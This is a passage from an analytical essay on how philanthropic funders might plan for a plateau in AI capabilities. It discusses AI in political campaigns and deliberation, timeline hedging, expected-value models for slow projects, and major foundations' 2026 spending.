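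The American midterm elections of November 2026 show how quickly campaigns can adopt AI. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, although both parties could buy the same tools. In October, Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that more than 70% of 220 videos made at least partly with AI didn't disclose it. The spending figures don't show whether the ads changed any votes, and ads lack the back-and-forth that made AI so persuasive in the experiments.

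The earlier contest formula suggests that neither side gains if both eventually use AI equally well. But reformers are often poorer than their opponents, so cheap persuasion may help them more. Even a charity that can't afford professional canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour in the fundraising experiment, can afford a chatbot. The AI in that experiment raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. This advantage could disappear once every charity uses chatbots and donors tire of them.

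Hackenburg and colleagues also note that AI companies could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even when both sides have equal access to the models. Those decisions, like the models' attitudes to animals, would matter more on a plateau.

### Helping people to agree

AI can also help people who disagree to find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in small groups, usually of five:

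1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the top statements.
4. The participants rank these and criticise the winner, and the system writes new versions for a final vote.

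In tests with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a cash incentive, so this doesn't show that AI outperforms professional mediators. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't converge. After people had criticised the first draft, the system gave the minority slightly more weight than its share of the group.

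The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change. The team measured opinions straight after the sessions, so nobody knows how long these shifts lasted.

Later work has been more cautious. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a public consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States, which produced a widely praised system but took 20 years. AI could shorten such a process by summarising thousands of opinions in seconds. However, people still have to read, write and come back for the next round, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the remaining bottleneck. Using AI may also reduce participation, since a study described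 in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, particularly if they already distrusted AI.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the criticism that maximising agreement may be the wrong goal for a deliberation system, since people can learn a lot from an argument that ends in disagreement. AI also doesn't reliably reduce hostility between political camps. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), the effects of arguing alongside an AI were smaller than expected and depended on which side people had to argue for.

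AI could make citizens' assemblies cheaper, but the larger obstacle is getting politicians to act once the participants agree. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, the government called a referendum, and 66% of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, 150 citizens proposed 149 climate measures in 2020, but the government weakened or dropped many of them.

### Can funders choose which tools come first?

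In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people worried about threats to humanity's survival should speed up the AI applications that reduce those threats. They described three kinds: tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting systems; tools that help groups cooperate, such as AI negotiators and treaty inspectors; and tools aimed at a particular danger, such as systems that detect new pathogens.

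Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argued that funders can influence the order in which applications arrive, even if they can't influence AI progress as a whole. A funder can pay for specialised training data, tests that show developers what to improve, computing power, or software that officials will use. None of this requires everyone's agreement, unlike an attempt to delay a dangerous technology. They accepted that companies would build most valuable tools eventually, and that a funder might gain only weeks or months in some cases. But they thought even that could be decisive if it meant a protective tool arrived before the danger it guards against. They suggested that about 30% of people working on such threats should focus on this.

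One reader, who preferred a figure closer to 5%, replied that forecasting and negotiation tools would mostly get built anyway, since politicians and businesses want them too. The authors answered that getting the tools even a little sooner could be valuable, and that the most important versions might not be the most profitable.

Much of the urgency of building defenses disappears on a plateau, because the models' dangerous abilities are already here and a defensive tool can no longer arrive before them. Bringing a detection system forward by six months would only cut six months of exposure. At the yearly risk of 0.5 percentage points used earlier, that would avoid at most a quarter of a percentage point of risk, and less if the system stopped only some outbreaks. The order still matters where a danger has yet to spread. For example, it would be much better to have DNA screening in place before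 open models match the best closed ones than after.

In one respect, a plateau strengthens the argument for specialised tools, because better models wouldn't soon replace them. A good set of labelled pathogen samples or a verification tool that two governments trust could stay useful for decades.

The reader's objection becomes stronger too, but only for tools that somebody will pay for. Companies would have decades to build negotiation software for mergers, so charity money would add little there. Funders should choose tools that earn little money, such as those for monitoring sewage for an unknown virus or checking a treaty that hasn't been signed. The tools should also be ones that late-2026 models can support, such as sorting genetic fragments. An AI inspector whose judgement both Washington and Moscow would accept would not qualify, because present models are weak at open-ended judgement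 and each side would suspect the other of tampering.

### Prospects for the three causes

Protection against natural pandemics would improve modestly, with earlier alerts and better vaccine designs. Deliberate attacks would become somewhat more likely, and it is unclear which effect would be larger. Public money matters more than either effect, since governments already know how to buy much of the best protection. Extra donations would probably do more good on a plateau than without AI, especially for sequencing, DNA screening, respirators and clean air, because the danger would be greater and the equipment would stay useful for a long time.

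Nuclear arms control would be almost unaffected. Independent analysts would get better at finding new silos and test sites, a cheap and worthwhile gain. The main danger is that governments put AI into warning systems and then give themselves less time to decide how to respond. Funders would probably do better to support agreements that protect decision time than new verification software, at least until the nuclear powers want another treaty.

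Political reform would become cheaper to campaign for but no easier to win on average. AI arguments seem unlikely to be a quick way to change people's moral outlook, because in the experiments even the best one lost most of its effect within a year. Citizens' assemblies are more promising, provided the government has committed in advance to acting on the result.

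## How should funders prepare for a plateau among other possible futures?

Funders should favour grants worth making whether transformative AI arrives early or late, and keep a smaller part of their budgets for slow work that is useful only if it arrives late. Nobody would recognise a plateau until it had lasted several years, so funders have to pay for slow work before anyone knows whether there will be time for it.

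### Planning for a range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that planners should prepare for the whole range of possible dates for transformative AI rather than choose between an early and a late one. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to trust a narrow forecast, and most forecasters give wide ranges. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting transformative AI soon, gives figures that imply a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By those figures, a planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

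Planners who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive shouldn't just plan for the date they like best. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planners also can't wait for the evidence to settle the question, because by then only crude responses will be left. Ord recommends hedging, which means spreading effort so that some of it is useful in each future likely enough to matter. Governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. People who already work on AI risk may focus too much on early arrival, and Ord thinks they probably underrate projects that take five years or more.

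Such projects include starting a research field, building an organisation and writing a book. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, and more than 10,000 have since joined. A book takes about five years to have a real effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses it would still be their best option about half the time after taking AI into account.

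The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the less the world will resemble today's when it does. By 2035, a burst bubble may have ruined the leading AI companies, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. Funders should therefore be wary of plans that depend on particular companies or officials, and more open to ideas that seem politically impossible now. A plateau would be an unusual case because politics and companies would change while the models stayed familiar, so a grant built around what late-2026 models can do would stay useful longer than one built around the people who now run AI policy.

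### When money for AI safety does most good

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage here means how much good a given effort does if a particular date turns out to be right. For work that aims to stop AI from taking control away from people, the formula is:

leverage = cut in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

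Two researchers separately estimated the value of the future on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Each multiplied the chances of avoiding dangers such as extreme concentration of power, pandemics and war.

| Date | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

They disagree widely about the level, but both rate 2035 highest, at 29% and 54% above 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced people who can start work immediately may well manage the larger cut. It is less convinced that funders can, because new organisations need time to hire and train, and few could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars within two years. It advises funders who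 want to prevent a takeover to aim at about 2035, and tentatively suggests 2045 for work that improves the future in other ways.

The numbers deserve little weight, since Forethought calls them rough and admits that the same people could rank 2027 first on a different day. The argument about how fast organisations can grow is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the value of the future.

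### The case for preparing for early arrival

Funders outside AI may have the opposite problem. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, argues that many of them still plan as if transformative AI won't arrive soon. Conrad, who makes grants for meat substitutes, puts the chance that it arrives within five years at between 25% and 60%, and cites the 2024 US election as a warning. Donald Trump had about an even chance of winning, yet few donors in global health and climate prepared for it, and the new administration then gutted the American aid agency and much of the country's climate law.

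Conrad suggests making more grants that would still be worthwhile if transformative AI arrived early. If AI made research on cultivated meat very fast, permission to sell the product could become the main bottleneck, so policy work would look better than laboratory work. Policy work would also be worthwhile on a plateau, because late-2026 AI does little to change laws, and repealing a state's ban on cultivated meat may leave the market open for decades.

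Conrad also wants funders to look for projects that might do ten to a hundred times as much good as their usual grants if transformative AI came soon. Such projects deserve some funding, but many would achieve little if AI plateaued instead. Conrad and Ord disagree less than they seem to, since Ord is mainly advising people who already think about AI every day and Conrad is advising people who don't.

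### Does AI outweigh other causes whatever the date?

A reader of Conrad's essay found it strange to expect transformative AI so soon and still make grants in another field. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, but meant the advice for those who stay. Conrad thought few would switch, partly because grantmakers know their own fields better than they know AI.

The possibility of a plateau is, by itself, a weak reason to fund bednets over AI safety. Suppose a dollar for AI safety does ten times as much good as a dollar for bednets if transformative AI comes soon, and half as much on a plateau. With a 25% chance of a plateau, the dollar for AI safety still does 7.6 times as much good on average. A plateau would have to be about 95% likely before bednets did more good.

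The factor of ten is the weak part of this calculation, because it should fall as more money arrives. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to AI safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026, about six times as much. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the next dollar now does a sixth as much good as it did in 2024, and the advantage over bednets drops from 7.6 to about 1.3. The real fall is probably smaller, since the need has grown too and the funder still finds grants it is excited about. But whether AI outweighs other causes depends more on how underfunded good AI projects still are than on whether AI plateaus.

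### What a slow project is worth

Imagine a project that pays 100 if the world stays recognisable until it matures and 20 if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the world stays recognisable, then:

value = 100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p

If the world could stay recognisable only in a plateau, the project would be worth 28 when the chance of a plateau was 10%, 40 at 25% and 60 at 50%. A quick project worth 45 in either future would be the better choice unless that chance was above 31%.

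But the world could also stay recognisable because AI improves steadily without transforming much. For a ten-year project, p is the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by the end of 2036, which could reasonably be anywhere from one in four to slightly better than even. The project is then worth between 40 and a little over 60. A project that matures in five years is worth more: 52 to 80 on Conrad's figures and 84 on Ord's. Funders who discount slow work by the chance of a strict plateau therefore discount it too heavily.

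Expected value alone would put the whole budget into the single best project. Spreading the money makes sense because the first grants in a field usually do more good than later ones. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and every grant pays off in only one of two futures, the best split is:

share for a plateau = p ÷ (p + k × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of a plateau, and k is how many times more good the same spending does if AI arrives early.

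| Chance of a plateau | Value of the slow project | Share for a plateau if k = 1 | Share for a plateau if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 10% | 4% |
| 25% | 40 | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 60 | 50% | 25% |

None of these shares is zero, even when early arrival is both more likely and more important. A funder should usually look first for grants that would be useful in both futures, which this split does not cover.

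### Acting now or waiting for cheaper research

If AI will soon make research cheaper, a funder might do better to wait. Consider a health programme that costs $6 million for research and $4 million for delivery, and then keeps saving lives every year. AI is expected to halve the research cost in five years, so waiting saves $3 million. Investing the full $10 million in the meantime at 4% above inflation adds about $2.2 million. If other charities can save a life for $5,000, the combined $5.2 million would save about 1,030 people. Waiting is better if:

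money gained ÷ cost of saving a life elsewhere > years of delay × lives saved per year

| Lives the programme saves each year | Lives lost to a five-year delay | Lives saved with the money gained | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 1,030 | Wait |
| 207 | 1,030 | 1,030 | Equal |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,030 | Act now |

The calculation changes if the benefits last for a fixed time. A bednet protects people for up to about three years no matter when someone buys it, so waiting changes who is protected more than how many people are.

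A plateau weakens the case for waiting, because funders can already get much of the saving in research costs. If better products built on the same models cut those costs by only another 10% over five years, waiting would save about $2.8 million, and acting now would be better for any programme that saves more than about 110 lives a year. Rapid progress would make research much cheaper, but would also make the programme more likely to be obsolete by the time it began.

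Funders can often avoid the choice by starting with the slow steps. A foundation could prepare trial sites and store blood samples now, then pay for the analysis once it costs less. Growing an organisation is also slow. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more to its grantees than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. Forethought adds that delaying some of the work for worlds where transformative AI arrives late has downsides.

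### Grants that suit a plateau

On a plateau, charitable money should go first to the steps that AI doesn't speed up, such as trial sites, field surveys, deliveries and guaranteed purchases. Funders can find these steps by asking applicants which budgeted work AI could do for a tenth of the price. Many budgets will still include large sums for literature reviews, translation and data cleaning, and funders can ask for that money to go to fieldwork instead.

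Funders should buy large amounts of AI-assisted research at low prices. Conrad suggests that grantmakers could do ten times as much desk research per grant. They will still need people to judge the results. Over two years in which AI got much better at analysis, GiveWell increased its research team from 38 to 79 because it had more money to direct and wanted to examine more kinds of programme.

Slow work also needs institutions that survive for decades. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after ten years, but movements can also lose their money, purpose or members. Long grants for general costs help an organisation survive years when its cause is out of fashion. Funders should also pay for junior staff to do some work that AI could do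 more cheaply, because a field that stops training beginners will have no experts in twenty years.

The next table sorts some uses of money by how they would fare in each future. The examples involving company shares, school pupils, junior politicians and safety plans come from Forethought.

| Use of money | If transformative AI arrives early | If AI plateaus |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator stockpiles | Useful within months | Useful for years |
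| Legalising cultivated meat | Removes a likely bottleneck | Gives investors time and a market |
| Open medical data | Stronger AI can use it at once | Eases a shortage that limits present AI |
| Bednets | Save lives before AI arrives | Save lives |
| Safety plans based on present techniques | Most useful | May be outdated when progress resumes |
| Shares in leading AI companies | Probably gain value | Probably lose value |
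| Outreach to school pupils | Most start work too late | Pupils have time to build careers |
| Support for junior politicians | Few reach high office in time | Some reach high office |
| Stricter ventilation codes | Few buildings change in time | Most of the benefit arrives |

Some grants that do well in both futures already have a funder. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* invited projects on clean air and protective equipment. A respirator stockpile is safer to fund than a building code, although the code might do more good if the plateau lasted thirty years.

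### AI safety during a plateau

Making later, stronger AI safe is itself a long-term cause, and a plateau would give researchers more time to work on it. Forethought expects the risk of takeover to be lower if AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027. Researchers would have eight to eighteen more years to learn, governments would know more about AI, and progress, once it sped up again, would probably be slower than if the research had been automated in 2027.

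But the money could disappear along with the sense of urgency. In both of the slow futures that GO-Science describes, investment cuts hold back safety research. Ord adds that people who warned about AI may lose influence if years pass without the effects they described. Meanwhile, developers would keep looking for a new design. If they had a 7% chance each year of finding one that restarted progress, they would have about a 52% chance of doing so within ten years. A government that closed its AI safety team after three quiet years would still have roughly even odds of needing it again within the next ten, the kind of surprise GO-Science warns about.

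A new design could also make some of the old research useless. Forethought suggests that present models may be unusually easy to train to respect human values because they learn from human writing. A later system that learned mainly by trial and error might not have this advantage. During a plateau, safety funders should therefore spread their money over methods that don't depend on one design, and keep funding independent testers even when there is little new to test. They could also pay for regular exercises in which officials practise responding to a sudden jump in capability. Each would cost far less than rebuilding a field after a breakthrough.

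This work would also become more neglected if other donors left, so an additional dollar could do more good than it does in the crowded field of 2026. That would partly make up for the research mattering later.

### What large funders did in 2026

Coefficient Giving is betting heavily on transformative AI arriving early, while hedging against later dates. It committed $352 million to AI safety, security and training in August, about as much as in all of 2025. One team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. The head of this work thinks most of it is worth doing "even under long timelines". This is true of some grants, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose measurements would help people notice both a plateau and its end. Biosecurity spending has also grown, from $65 million in 2025 to more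 than $150 million so far in 2026. Coefficient Giving has also nearly tripled the money available for groups that encourage effective giving and help people find useful careers, which is a clearer investment in the long run.

GiveWell's plans depend much less on AI. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and had passed $400 million by the middle of 2026. About $50 million of what it had committed by then fills urgent gaps left by cuts in foreign aid. Its total for 2026 is likely to be around $1 billion. Most bednets and medicines deliver their benefits within a few years, so these grants do well whether or not AI plateaus.

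The Gates Foundation's plan fits a plateau best. In January 2026 it announced a steady budget of $9 billion a year, as part of a plan to spend $200 billion before it closes in 2045 (Gates Foundation, 2026). That schedule makes the most sense if the world still needs vaccines and clinics in the 2040s. Beaty (2026) reports that the foundation has kept to its plan despite the U.S. government's cuts to foreign aid.

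The foundation will also spend at least $1 billion over two years, roughly 6% of its budget, on widening access to AI. *盖茨基金会承诺投入10亿美元* (江, 2026) gives the expected split as about 40% for education, 40% for health, 10% for farming and 10% for digital infrastructure, including data on languages that AI handles badly. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026) notes that the foundation focuses more on spreading AI's benefits than on safeguards. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, doesn't expect AI to replace aid, and *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports his view that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

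The OpenAI Foundation, the charity linked to the AI company, has chosen several projects that could help in both futures. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026 for work that includes Alzheimer's disease, open health data, protection against biological threats and the safety of AI models. The foundation has since said it is well on its way to that goal, though its team is still small and it is hiring for more than 20 jobs. Open health data is probably the best fit for a plateau, since researchers could keep using it with the same models for decades.

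Much of the new charitable money depends on AI companies doing well. Reuters' *Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026) reports that Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, and Anthropic says the stake will increase as the company grows. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and charities are preparing to expand. If AI plateaued, these shares would probably lose value just as slow projects became more worthwhile.

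Donors who want to fund slow work on a plateau should therefore sell some of their AI shares early. A donor whose $100 million in shares halved in value would have $50 million left, but one who had sold $40 million of them beforehand would have $70 million. Selling early would leave the donor with less money if the shares rose instead. Charities can protect themselves by asking for several years' funding in cash and by not relying on pledges of unsold shares to hire permanent staff.
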